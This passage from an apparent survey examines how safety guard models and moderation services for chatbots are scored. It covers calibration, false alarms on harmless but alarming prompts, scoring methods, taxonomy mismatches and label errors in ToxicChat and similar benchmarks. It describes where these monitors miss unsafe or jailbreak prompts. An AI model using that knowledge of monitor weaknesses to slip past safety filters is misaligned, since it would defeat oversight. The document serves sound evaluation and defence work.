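Bₘ is the set of prompts in bin m, and N is the total number of prompts. If a detector's confidence averages 95% across a bin of 100 verdicts and 80 of them are right, the gap for that bin is 15 percentage points.

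Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, 14.4%, which was still above the 10% that they describe as typically poor. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a model can classify prompts well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities.

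Lek and colleagues report lower errors for newer models. Across seven datasets, three of which test chatbot replies, the average error was 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard, 0.0951 for Llama Guard 3, and 0.1384 for the largest Qwen3Guard model they tested. On ToxicChat alone, the error was 0.040 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.120 for the Qwen3Guard model.

These figures are hard to compare across papers. Liu and colleagues report an error of 19.8% for WildGuard on ToxicChat, while Lek and colleagues report 8.0%. The choice of bins and the method of extracting probabilities can both affect the result.

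A detector with a low calibration error can also be useless. If it gave every ToxicChat prompt a 7.1% chance of being toxic, its error would be close to zero, but it could not tell toxic prompts from harmless ones. Good calibration on a benchmark also does not carry over to traffic with a different prevalence. Suppose a score of 50% is accurate when 7.1% of prompts are toxic. If toxic prompts fell to 0.1% of traffic but otherwise looked the same, only about 1.3% of prompts with that score would be toxic.

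### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Random samples of chats contain few harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", so researchers collect them in separate tests. XSTest mixes them with harmful prompts. PHTest contains similar harmless prompts, along with some controversial ones that Lek and colleagues left out. Every flag on a harmless prompt is a false alarm.

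WildGuard had an AUPRC of 0.989 on XSTest in Lek and colleagues' tests, yet it wrongly flagged 23% of the PHTest prompts. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12%, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%, and the 2-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian flagged 72%. The largest ShieldGemma model had the lowest rate, 2%, but its F1 on ToxicChat was only 30.2%. A detector can do well on a harmless set by flagging almost nothing, so its false alarm rate needs to be read together with its recall.

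NotInject tests whether words typical of attempts to hijack a chatbot's instructions cause false alarms. Granite Guardian's false positive rate rose from 1.8% on prompts with one such word to 10.6% on prompts with three. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts, but each level had only 113, so its true false positive rate on prompts with three such words could still be about 3%.

False positive rates on these sets overstate the rate in ordinary traffic, but errors on such prompts can still matter there. If one benign prompt in 100 resembled those in PHTest, WildGuard's 23% false positive rate on them would add 0.23 percentage points to its overall rate, more than twice a limit of 0.1%. These sets can also separate detectors that perform similarly on ordinary prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* compared two retrained versions of a guard model. With thresholds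 set on WildChat, they had similar recall at most of the false positive rates tested, but one flagged about half as many harmless XSTest prompts as the other.

### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which detector ranks prompts better overall? | AUROC | Number of toxic prompts |
| Which ranks them better when errors near the top count most? | AUPRC | Prevalence and method of calculation |
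| How much will it catch if very few innocent users may be stopped? | Recall at a fixed low FPR | Number and source of benign prompts |
| What share of its flags will be right? | Precision | Prevalence in the operator's traffic |
| How good are its default verdicts? | F1 at the default threshold | Precision, recall and prevalence |
| Is it worth using? | Net benefit | Relative cost of misses and false alarms |
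| Can its scores serve as probabilities? | Calibration plot or ECE | Prevalence and choice of bins |
| Do alarming words mislead it? | FPR on sets such as PHTest | Recall on toxic prompts |

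## Turning verdicts into scores and comparing detectors

AUPRC, AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate all require prompts to be ranked from most to least likely to be toxic. Few detectors output a single score to rank by. Moderation services return a score for each category of harm, guard models generate a verdict as text, and some systems output only yes or no. Testers often have to build the ranking themselves, and how they do so affects the published results.

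### Building a ranking

Testers usually take a moderation service's highest category score as the prompt's overall score. A prompt that scores 0.70 for violence, 0.20 for harassment and less for everything else gets 0.70. Inan and colleagues count a flag as correct whichever category produced it, so a service gets credit even for flagging a drug recipe as harassment. Using the highest score also treats 0.70 for violence and 0.70 for sexual content as equally strong evidence. If a service tends to give harmless prompts high scores in one category, that category makes the overall ranking of prompts less accurate.

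For a guard model such as Llama Guard, testers base the score on the first word of its output. Hu and colleagues subtract the model's raw score for "safe" from its raw score for "unsafe". Chu and colleagues use the probability of the word the model produced, or 1 minus that probability if the word is "safe". Both methods rank inputs the same way when "safe" and "unsafe" account for all the probability, so the choice should rarely matter.

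A bigger change in scoring method does affect AUPRC. Lek and colleagues scored their model, LLaDA-Guard, in two ways without retraining it. Comparing how well each label explained the prompt gave an AUPRC of 0.845 on ToxicChat and 0.857 on OpenAI's test set. Reading the probability of the verdict word gave 0.816 on both. They had trained the model for the first method, which probably explains much of the gap.

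Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", which a tester can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Taiwanese prompts, Chu and colleagues found that strict mode had a higher F1 than loose mode, but its false positive rate of 3.9% was about three times as high. Lek and colleagues report results only for strict mode, which they describe as the best-performing variant.

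### Systems that return only a verdict

A system that answers only "toxic" or "not toxic" has one precision and one recall, so it has no precision-recall curve. Testers usually report F1 instead. Inan and colleagues did this for GPT-4 and for Microsoft's Azure service, which gives severity ratings instead of probabilities. The table shows their results on Llama Guard's own test prompts, with a threshold of 0.5 for the detectors that give probabilities.

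| Detector | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 88.0% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4 | none | 71.7% | 94.7% | 81.6% |
| Azure | none | 78.8% | 51.5% | 62.3% |
| OpenAI's service | 0.764 | 87.4% | 25.0% | 38.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 81.7% | 21.9% | 34.6% |

GPT-4's F1 is more than twice that of OpenAI's moderation service. But about 48% of the prompts in this collection are unsafe, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 65%, well above the service's 38.9%. The service's AUPRC of 0.764 shows that it ranked the prompts much better than chance, so its low F1 was mostly due to its threshold. A fairer test would lower that threshold until the service's recall matched GPT-4's and then compare precision. Hu and colleagues similarly compared GPT-4o with their own detector at the same false positive rate.

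Guard models that reason before answering are harder to get scores from. Their first words begin an explanation, so the probability of the first word gives no information about the verdict. A tester could use the probability of the verdict word at the end, but the written reasoning has usually determined the verdict by then. This fits the earlier finding by Ovalle and colleagues that reasoning models give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Running the model ten times and counting "unsafe" verdicts would take ten times the compute and give only eleven possible scores.

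Recent papers mostly avoid the problem by scoring the final verdict. *ConsisGuard* reports only F1 for reasoning guard models and the models it compares them with. Chu and colleagues compare gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with other guard models by F1 and false positive rate. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses verdicts to test 18 guard models, including some that explain their decisions.

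Scoring only a detector's verdict misses cases where the verdict contradicts the detector's reasoning. *ConsisGuard* describes models that identify a harmful request in their reasoning and then answer "safe", and others that explain why a prompt is harmless and then flag it. Such a verdict still counts as correct in F1 if it matches the label. An operator who keeps the explanations as a record of why prompts were blocked would need to check for these contradictions separately.

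### Handling different lists of harms

A detector and a benchmark often have different taxonomies, the harm categories and rules behind their verdicts and labels. Llama Guard's taxonomy is part of its instructions, so a tester can replace it with the benchmark's. Inan and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's test set. Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837 with its own taxonomy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions of them, and 0.872 when the instructions also included two to four examples for each category. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856, so Llama Guard outperformed it only with the examples.

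Some guard models have no built-in policy, so testers must supply one. For gpt-oss-safeguard, Chu and colleagues used Llama Guard's policy, which had also guided their labels. With that policy, gpt-oss-safeguard had a false positive rate of 7.0%, the highest in their test, but a policy written for it might have produced a different result.

Testers can't change a moderation service's categories, so they have to adapt the scoring. Markov and colleagues matched each benchmark label to the closest category and marked the approximate matches. Inan and colleagues object that such matches can be subjective. A service may also lack a matching category, as Perspective API does for self-harm. Even when two categories share a name, the line between acceptable and unacceptable text may differ.

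When testers score a detector on one category of toxic prompt, they can count either all other prompts or only the benign ones as negatives. Suppose a benchmark has 20 prompts about self-harm, 80 about violence and 900 benign ones. A detector flags 18 of the self-harm prompts, 40 of the violent ones and 9 of the benign ones. Its recall for self-harm is 90% with either method, but its precision is 27% (18/67) if the violent prompts count as negatives and 67% (18/27) if the tester leaves them out.

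The first method penalizes a detector that flags a violent prompt as harmful but doesn't identify the kind of harm. The second removes some of the prompts that are hardest to tell apart from self-harm, and Inan and colleagues warn that this can make results too optimistic. They used the first method for Llama Guard and the second for services tested on unfamiliar taxonomies. Even with the more lenient method, OpenAI's service had an AUPRC of 0.035 for requests about guns and illegal weapons and 0.085 for drugs and other controlled substances. Based on the number of prompts in each category, random rankings would have scored about 0.02 and 0.07. Llama Guard scored 0.798 and 0.944.

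### The advantage of familiar labels

Llama Guard easily beat OpenAI's service on Llama Guard's own test set, but fell slightly behind on OpenAI's set unless its instructions included examples. Markov and colleagues found a similar pattern a year earlier when they compared OpenAI's detector with Perspective API. The table shows AUPRC for the labels they could match exactly to a category in both detectors.

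| Test data | Label | Perspective API | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public set | Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI's public set | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| Jigsaw comments | Insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw comments | Identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| TweetEval (tweets) | Hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| Stormfront (a white supremacist forum) | Hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

OpenAI's detector clearly led on OpenAI's own data, and Jigsaw's Perspective led on four of the five labels in Jigsaw's data. Markov and colleagues conclude that matching taxonomies is important. But three of the four labels on which Perspective led matched OpenAI's categories only approximately, and each detector led on one of the two labels that matched exactly. OpenAI had also trained its detector on half of Jigsaw's training data, which may have narrowed the gap. The evidence that a detector has an advantage on its maker's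 data is therefore stronger for OpenAI than for Perspective.

In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) trained Llama Guard further on 11,000 examples labelled under NVIDIA's taxonomy, to teach it a new set of rules. On their own test set, its AUPRC rose only from 0.930 to 0.941, but its F1 rose from 62% to 85%. The original model already ranked the examples well, so the extra training mainly changed where it drew the line between safe and unsafe.

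The best place to draw the line between safe and unsafe depended on the benchmark. NVIDIA's annotators had marked ambiguous examples "Needs Caution". The version of the model trained to treat these as unsafe had the higher F1 on NVIDIA's data (85% against 76%). The version trained to treat them as safe had the higher F1 on ToxicChat (68% against 64%) and on OpenAI's set (77% against 68%).

A detector tested on its maker's own data can benefit from more than familiar rules. Inan and colleagues randomly split one collection into training and test data, so Llama Guard's test prompts also shared their source, writing style and annotators with its training prompts. These results cannot separate the effects of familiar rules and familiar text.

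### Why the same detector gets different scores on ToxicChat

Inan and colleagues published the first widely repeated AUPRC figures for ToxicChat in 2023. Two 2024 papers reported higher results from new tests of Llama Guard.

| Paper | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Perspective API | Llama Guard's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inan and colleagues, 2023 | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 | ToxicChat's rules |
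| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | 0.664 | not retested | not retested | Its own rules |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.701 | 0.631 | not tested | Its own rules |

*AEGIS* also lists 0.588 and 0.532 for the two services, but Ghosh and colleagues copied these numbers from the Llama Guard paper, so they do not confirm the earlier results.

The instructions may explain part of Llama Guard's improvement. Both later papers used Llama Guard's own rules and reported higher scores than Inan and colleagues, who used ToxicChat's rules. But different instructions cannot explain the gap between the two later scores, 0.664 and 0.701, or the higher score for OpenAI's service, which takes no instructions.

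A change in the labels could have raised both detectors' scores. ToxicChat's original paper reports that 7.10% of its prompts are toxic, or about 722. Hu and colleagues count 384 toxic prompts in the training half and 362 in the test half, or 746 in total, so they must have used a version with revised labels. The net difference is only about 24 prompts, but more labels may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Relabeling some of the detectors' apparent false alarms as toxic would raise both scores.

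The choice of test prompts is a less likely cause of the difference. Inan and colleagues describe ToxicChat as having 10,000 samples but do not say whether they used all of them. Hu and colleagues used the whole test half, including the prompts that nobody read. If Inan and colleagues had left out the unread prompts, their scores should have been the same or higher, since extra benign prompts can only lower AUPRC. If they used the full dataset, chance could explain part of the difference. With 362 toxic prompts, a rough standard error for an AUPRC of 0.70 is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 362), or 0.024. Llama Guard's score rose by 0.075, about three times that standard error.

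OpenAI may also have updated its service between the two tests. Inan and colleagues list eleven categories and Hu and colleagues used 18 scores, but this difference may not reflect an update. Seven of the eleven category names contain a hyphen or slash, so the 18 scores may be the original eleven with seven repeated under another spelling. Repeated scores would not affect the maximum score. An update to OpenAI's service cannot explain Llama Guard's higher score, because Meta had released a fixed copy of the model.

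Results on OpenAI's test set were much more consistent. With its own rules, Llama Guard scored 0.837, 0.845 and 0.847 in the three papers. OpenAI's service scored 0.856 in 2023 and 0.870 in Hu and colleagues' test. A general difference in how the researchers extracted the scores would probably have affected these results too. The higher ToxicChat scores therefore most likely came from revised labels combined with different instructions, and possibly also from changes to OpenAI's service.

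Llama Guard scored higher than the other detector in both papers that tested the two. Its lead in 2023 was 0.038, but its own score changed by twice that much between the 2023 and 2024 papers. Comparing Llama Guard's score from one paper with a rival's from another could easily reverse the order.

Researchers have little time left to check Perspective's 2023 score. The service closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw said it would handle access requests only until February.

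### Guard models compared in 2026

Lek and colleagues ran 13 guard models on the same data, using each model's official instruction format. The table lists them by AUPRC on ToxicChat. The numbers after the names give the model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Guard model | ToxicChat AUPRC | ToxicChat F1 | OpenAI set AUPRC | OpenAI set F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.905 | 69.0% | 0.864 | 68.3% |
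| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.898 | 68.9% | 0.862 | 68.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.878 | 64.4% | 0.857 | 66.1% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.845 | 77.6% | 0.857 | 75.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.838 | 70.6% | 0.852 | 72.6% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.820 | 76.8% | 0.852 | 77.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.800 | 68.3% | 0.887 | 78.9% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.788 | 72.8% | 0.847 | 73.0% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.637 | 30.2% | 0.691 | 50.9% |
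| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.597 | 17.0% | 0.613 | 16.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.579 | 54.0% | 0.873 | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.560 | 51.2% | 0.794 | 73.7% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.536 | 37.9% | 0.704 | 60.2% |

A different model scores best in each of the four columns. Llama Guard 3 ranks eleventh by AUPRC on ToxicChat but second on OpenAI's set, where it also has the best F1. ShieldGemma 27B did much worse than the 9B version on both datasets, so larger models are not always better.

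Qwen3Guard's low F1 scores may be partly due to running it in strict mode, which flags every prompt rated "controversial". Loose mode might have produced far fewer false alarms on ToxicChat, where benign prompts outnumber toxic ones by about thirteen to one.

*ConsisGuard* reports similar F1 scores for most of the models it shares with the table. On ToxicChat, it gives 70.8% for WildGuard, 67.9% for ShieldGemma 9B and 53.1% for Llama Guard 3, all within one point of the table's scores. ShieldGemma 2B is an exception, with 6.9% in *ConsisGuard* and 17.0% in the table.

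Wu and colleagues report the kinds of errors guard models make on a benchmark of 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts come from a collection that includes many deliberate attacks, and the ordinary ones from WildChat. A majority vote of three language models labelled 57% of the prompts unsafe. PolyGuard 8B, a model for 17 languages, had the highest F1, 91.2%. It missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. If only 7.1% of prompts were toxic, as in ToxicChat, those error rates would give it a precision of about 43%.

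Most of the other models leaned towards one kind of error. Llama Guard 1 and 4, Llama Guard 3 8B, WildGuard, NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed unsafe prompts much more often than they flagged safe ones. Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models did the opposite.

Wu and colleagues' result for ShieldGemma 2B looks suspicious. They report an F1 of 49.4% and a recall well above precision, so precision must have been below 49.4%, whereas flagging prompts at random would have given about 57%. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the same model wrongly flagged only 2.5% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in PHTest. Wu and colleagues may have given the model unsuitable instructions or misread its output.

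### How averaging can change the winner

Papers often average a detector's results over several benchmarks. Weighting by sample count gives larger benchmarks more influence, while a plain average counts every benchmark equally. *ConsisGuard* weights by sample count, and on its five prompt benchmarks the reasoning model GuardReasoner 3B has an average F1 of 80.5%, compared with 77.7% for WildGuard. With a plain average of the same results, WildGuard is slightly ahead, 84.0% to 83.9%.

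| Benchmark | WildGuard | GuardReasoner 3B |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 70.8% | 78.2% |
| HarmBench | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| OpenAI's set | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Aegis | 89.7% | 91.4% |
| WildGuard's test set | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| **Average by sample** | 77.7% | 80.5% |
| **Plain average** | 84.0% | 83.9% |

WildGuard's largest lead is on HarmBench, a small set of harmful requests that counts for a fifth of the plain average, while GuardReasoner's is on ToxicChat, the largest of the five benchmarks. Neither the plain average nor the size-weighted one reflects how often an operator would see each kind of prompt, because benchmark sizes depend on what the makers could collect or label.

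The choice of benchmarks also affects how detectors rank. Lek and colleagues average scores over six datasets, three of which test chatbot replies rather than prompts. LLaDA-Guard has the best average F1 at 84.9%, followed by WildGuard at 84.8%. On the three prompt datasets alone, LLaDA-Guard is still first at 80.5%, but NemoGuard is second at 80.3% and WildGuard falls to 79.2%. The largest Qwen3Guard model has the best average AUPRC over all six datasets, but the 4B version is slightly better on prompts.

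Lek and colleagues also compare models by average rank, which reduces the influence of very high or low scores. Averaging the ranks for AUPRC and F1 over the six datasets gives 3.4 for LLaDA-Guard, 3.5 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 3.6 for WildGuard, which is practically a tie.

Ranks also don't show how large each win is. On the three prompt datasets, Llama Guard 3 has a better average rank by AUPRC than NemoGuard, 5.7 against 7.0, because it beats NemoGuard on two of them, by 0.021 and 0.057. But it loses on ToxicChat by 0.241, so its average AUPRC is lower, 0.809 against 0.863. Its better rank also depends on which other models are in the test. Without the three Qwen3Guard models, Llama Guard 3 and NemoGuard would tie with an average rank of 4.

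## Wrong labels and disagreement about what is toxic

Every measure of a detector depends on the labels being correct. Labels can be unreliable for three reasons. An annotator may make a mistake, such as overlooking an insult in a long text. The rules may be too vague to settle a case, so even careful annotators have to guess. Or annotators may understand a rule the same way but disagree about whether a prompt is offensive or dangerous enough to break it. Checking labels corrects mistakes and clearer rules reduce guessing, but neither resolves disagreement about how offensive or dangerous a prompt is.

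### Doubtful labels in ToxicChat

Hu and colleagues list the test prompts on which their detector, MULI, disagreed most strongly with ToxicChat's labels.

| ToxicChat's label | MULI's view | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Very likely toxic | "Naughty lines" to say to a partner |
| Benign | Very likely toxic | A made-up tweet by an OnlyFans model with two sexual terms |
| Benign | Very likely toxic | "Something risque" |
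| Toxic | Very likely benign | An opinion on a person whom the user calls terrible |
| Toxic | Very likely benign | A comparison of the names in two texts, one containing an obscene remark |
| Toxic | Very likely benign | "Walter whites recipe" (Walter White is a television character who makes methamphetamine) |

ToxicChat's annotators started from a definition written for tweets, which covers profanity and targeted insults. By that definition, the insult and the obscene remark are toxic and the requests for naughty lines and something risqué are benign, so these four labels are correct. The drug recipe contains no profanity or insult, so the annotators must have applied a second rule, that a request for harmful content is toxic. It is unclear whether that rule also covers mildly sexual content. Only the tweet's label looks like a careless mistake. Hu and colleagues describe MULI's failures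 as ambiguous borderline cases, which fits this reading.

The LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts that Hu and colleagues labelled themselves have the same problem. They labelled a request for an essay about two named people having sex as benign, but a prompt containing a fan letter that praises recipes for eating children as toxic. It is hard to think of a written rule that would clearly produce both labels.

These lists contain only the most extreme disagreements, so they cannot show how common errors are. They would also miss any mistake that ToxicChat's annotators made consistently, because MULI learned from their labels on the other half of the data and would probably have learned the same mistake.

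### Two versions of the labels

The later version of ToxicChat's labels marks more prompts as toxic and more as jailbreaks. The approximate counts in the first column are calculated from the percentages Lin and colleagues reported.

| | Lin and colleagues, 2023 | Hu and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,166 | 10,165 |
| Toxic | about 722 (7.10%) | 746 (7.34%) |
| Jailbreak | about 178 (1.75%) | 204 (2.01%) |

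The two increases are almost equal, and jailbreak prompts count as toxic in ToxicChat, so the simplest explanation is that a revision relabelled as jailbreaks about 25 prompts that had previously counted as benign. The number of prompts labelled by people also rose by 20, from 5,634 to the 5,654 that *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* uses. Some of the new jailbreak prompts may therefore be ones that Perspective API had scored as harmless and nobody had read. The totals alone cannot confirm this.

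In their paper, Lin and colleagues give only the earlier figures and do not explain the change. Anyone who publishes a ToxicChat score should therefore state the version.

### How many labels are wrong

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched for label errors in 11 datasets used to train harmless language models. The method assumes that texts with similar meanings should have the same label. It represents each text as a list of numbers and finds its nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar numbers. It uses how often neighbours' labels agree to estimate how many toxic texts are labelled benign and how many benign texts are labelled toxic. It then flags the texts whose labels agree least with their neighbours' labels, using the estimated error rates to set how many it flags.

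The method flagged an average of 6.16% of labels as suspected errors across the 11 datasets. Seven of the datasets are categories of one collection, Jigsaw's Civil Comments, with rates from 2.22% for obscenity to 5.74% for identity attacks. The other four are sets of conversations. The rates were 4.46% for SafeRLHF and 6.96% for BeaverTails, both from Peking University, and 12.36% and 15.11% for two sets from Anthropic. People did not check all of the suspected errors.

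Some of the labels flagged as errors may be correct. In one BeaverTails exchange, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the assistant replies that this cannot be done legally. Zhu and colleagues change the label from unsafe to safe, which is right for the reply but doubtful for the request. The method also assumes that similar texts should have the same label, which is less reliable for prompts than for comments. The software may class a question about killing a Python process as similar to one about killing a person, and could then flag a correct label as wrong. If annotators mislabelled a whole group of similar prompts, the method would flag none of them because the labels would all agree.

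An overall error rate can also hide a serious problem with the toxic labels. Zhu and colleagues propose a credibility score that treats both classes equally. With two labels, it simplifies to:

credibility = 1 − √((a² + b²) / 2)

Here a is the share of benign texts with a toxic label, and b is the share of toxic texts with a benign label. Suppose 7% of prompts are toxic, a is 1% and b is 20%. Only 2.3% of all labels are wrong, but credibility is 0.86 because annotators labeled one in five toxic prompts as benign.

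Human checks give firmer evidence but usually cover only suspicious items. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* used software to find suspected label errors in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio, and had people review the flagged items. Confirmed errors made up at least 3.3% of labels on average. According to *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), correcting the errors changed how models ranked.

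*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate for ToxicChat. Its system uses one language model to argue that a chatbot's reply breaks written policies, another to defend the reply and a third to decide. Three people reviewed items that the system had flagged and changed a label only if all three agreed. They reversed 14.44% of the ToxicChat labels, which would be 39 of the 270 conversations in the sample, and 14.67% of the BeaverTails labels.

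The ToxicChat figure doesn't measure the error rate of the whole dataset, because the sample was deliberately balanced and so contained a much larger share of toxic prompts than the full dataset. In addition, CourtGuard judges replies under policies from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons, while ToxicChat's labels concern the user's message. If a chatbot refuses a toxic request, the toxic label and a verdict of "safe" can both be right. This mismatch may also explain why no system that Suleymanov and colleagues tested exceeded 77% accuracy on ToxicChat, although many exceeded 85% elsewhere.

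A larger project relabelled all its data instead of looking only for errors. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, collected 32,460 items from nine safety datasets, including 4,984 from ToxicChat. Three language models from different companies labelled each item as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, by which of 15 kinds of harm it involved. The models' labels matched completely for 20,133 items. Trained annotators decided the labels for the other 12,327 (38%).

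That 38% overstates disagreement about safety because it includes items that all the models called unsafe but for which they named different harms. Mo and colleagues do not report how many original labels changed, so their work gives no error rate for ToxicChat. People did not decide the labels for items on which the models agreed, so any mistake that all three models made probably remains.

Labels for the kind of harm seem less reliable than labels for safe or unsafe. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' actions, five reviewers checked every item and changed few of the safe or unsafe labels. But among the items still labeled unsafe, they made 165 corrections to the labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure or the resulting harm. If prompt benchmarks are similar, scores for single categories such as self-harm are less trustworthy than overall scores.

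### When people disagree

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of disagreement covered here. It had 17,280 people in the United States rate social media comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. When Perspective API scored a comment as 90% likely to be toxic, only half the participants agreed. The score is supposed to be the likelihood that an audience would see a comment as toxic, so about nine in ten should have agreed.

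Part of this gap may come from converting a five-point scale into a yes or no. Participants rated comments from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if it received the middle rating or higher. If they did the same in the main study, a person who found a comment slightly toxic would count as disagreeing with Perspective.

People disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. This figure is probably much higher than it would be for a random sample, because the researchers deliberately included many contested comments. Half of the comments had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8. In a pilot, agreement was 65% to 68% in that range and 90% for comments that scored below 0.1.

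Some of the disagreement arises because the word "toxic" is vague. In one study, 79 people explained how they decide whether a comment is toxic. About 60% mentioned insults or demeaning language, a third mentioned attacks on identity, 19% mentioned profanity, and about 10% mentioned comments that were off topic or unconstructive. Without a common definition, these people would disagree about how to label many comments.

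Personal experience also affects what people call toxic. With other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. If 30% of other participants called a comment toxic, about 41% of LGBTQ+ participants would. People who regularly saw others being targeted were less likely to call comments toxic, perhaps because they had become used to such language. A benchmark's labels therefore depend partly on who does the labelling. Four researchers at one university labelled ToxicChat, so its labels are more consistent but represent few points of view.

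DICES, a dataset of conversations with AI systems, preserves differences between raters' judgments. According to TensorFlow's catalogue, it contains many safety ratings for each conversation, detailed information about the raters, and the distribution of votes within demographic groups. Researchers can use it to test different ways of combining the votes. But the ratings concern the safety of conversations, so they do not directly measure disagreement about prompts.

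The best evidence so far on how much people agree about toxicity in prompts comes from Ferrao and colleagues, who had annotators relabel only hard prompts from WildGuardMix. The annotators had a kappa of 0.55, but people probably agree much more often on ordinary prompts.

### Why 96% agreement can be weak evidence

Most of the 96.11% agreement in ToxicChat's trial was on harmless prompts, so it is weak evidence of consistent labelling. Two people who each marked 7.22% of prompts as toxic would agree on 85.6% of all prompts even if they never marked the same one as toxic. Lin and colleagues also cite the similar toxicity rates in the trial and the full dataset as a sign of consistency. This is weak evidence too, because people can mark the same share of prompts as toxic without marking the same ones.

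Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator had labelled at random while marking the same share of prompts toxic. For two annotators who each mark 7.22% as toxic, pₑ is 0.0722² + 0.9278² = 0.866. If the 96.11% is the average agreement between two annotators, kappa is (0.961 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866) = 0.71.

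Lin and colleagues do not specify whether the 96.11% is the agreement between pairs of annotators or the share of prompts on which all four agreed. If it is agreement between pairs, two annotators would each mark 52 of the 720 prompts as toxic, but only 38 of these would be the same, so the second annotator would confirm 73% of the first one's toxic labels. If it is the share on which all four agreed, pairs agreed more often than 96.11%. Kappa would then be between 0.81 and 0.85, and a second annotator would confirm 82% to 87% of toxic labels.

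Kappa also has a weakness: it falls when toxic prompts become very rare, even if two annotators still independently catch 90% of toxic prompts and wrongly mark 1% of benign ones as toxic.

| Share of prompts that are toxic | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| 7% | 96.9% | 0.77 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.07 |

The annotators are equally careful in all three cases. In the last case, most of the prompts they mark as toxic are harmless, and they rarely mark the same harmless prompt. Raw agreement is therefore highest in the case where the toxic labels are least reliable. Kappa is low in that case, but a low kappa alone isn't enough to tell whether the annotators were careless or the harm was rare. A benchmark paper would be more informative if it reported how many prompts both annotators marked as toxic, how many only one marked and how many neither marked.

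Automatic tools show the same problem. On ShareChat's user messages, Detoxify flagged 4.1% and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9%. Even if Detoxify flagged every message that OpenAI's service did, about 29% of Detoxify's flags would be on messages that OpenAI's service did not flag. At these rates, the two tools could also agree on 93% of messages without flagging any of the same ones. Using one tool to check another's labels therefore shows little unless the tester compares which messages each tool flagged.

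### How wrong labels change AUPRC

Changing one label near the top of a ranking can have a large effect. In the earlier example of 20 prompts, the toxic ones were at ranks 1, 3 and 8, and average precision (AP) was 0.681. If the prompt at rank 2 turns out to be toxic, AP becomes:

AP = (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/8) / 4 = 0.875

The detector's scores have not changed, but a flag that looked like a bad false alarm was correct. AUROC rises much less, from 0.882 to 0.938. If an annotator instead wrongly labelled the benign prompt at the bottom of the ranking (rank 20) as toxic, AP would fall from 0.681 to 0.560, because the detector would appear to have missed a toxic prompt completely.

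A benchmark with thousands of prompts is less sensitive to one label, but a few dozen can matter. Consider a detector that ranks every truly toxic prompt in ToxicChat's test half above every truly benign one. Suppose some of the 362 toxic labels belong to benign prompts, and an equal number of toxic prompts have benign labels. If the errors are random, the perfect detector would get roughly these scores:

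| Wrong labels among 5,083 | AUPRC | AUROC | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 14 (0.3%) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 98% |
| 36 (0.7%) | 0.91 | 0.97 | 95% |
| 72 (1.4%) | 0.83 | 0.95 | 90% |

With fewer than 1% of ToxicChat's labels wrong, a perfect detector would have an AUPRC of about 0.91, almost the same as MULI's published 0.913. MULI is certainly not perfect, but a detector trained on ToxicChat can learn the annotators' consistent mistakes and raise its score by repeating them. A better detector not trained on the dataset would score lower on those examples. So near the top of the scale, a higher AUPRC may mean better detection or just closer imitation of the annotators.

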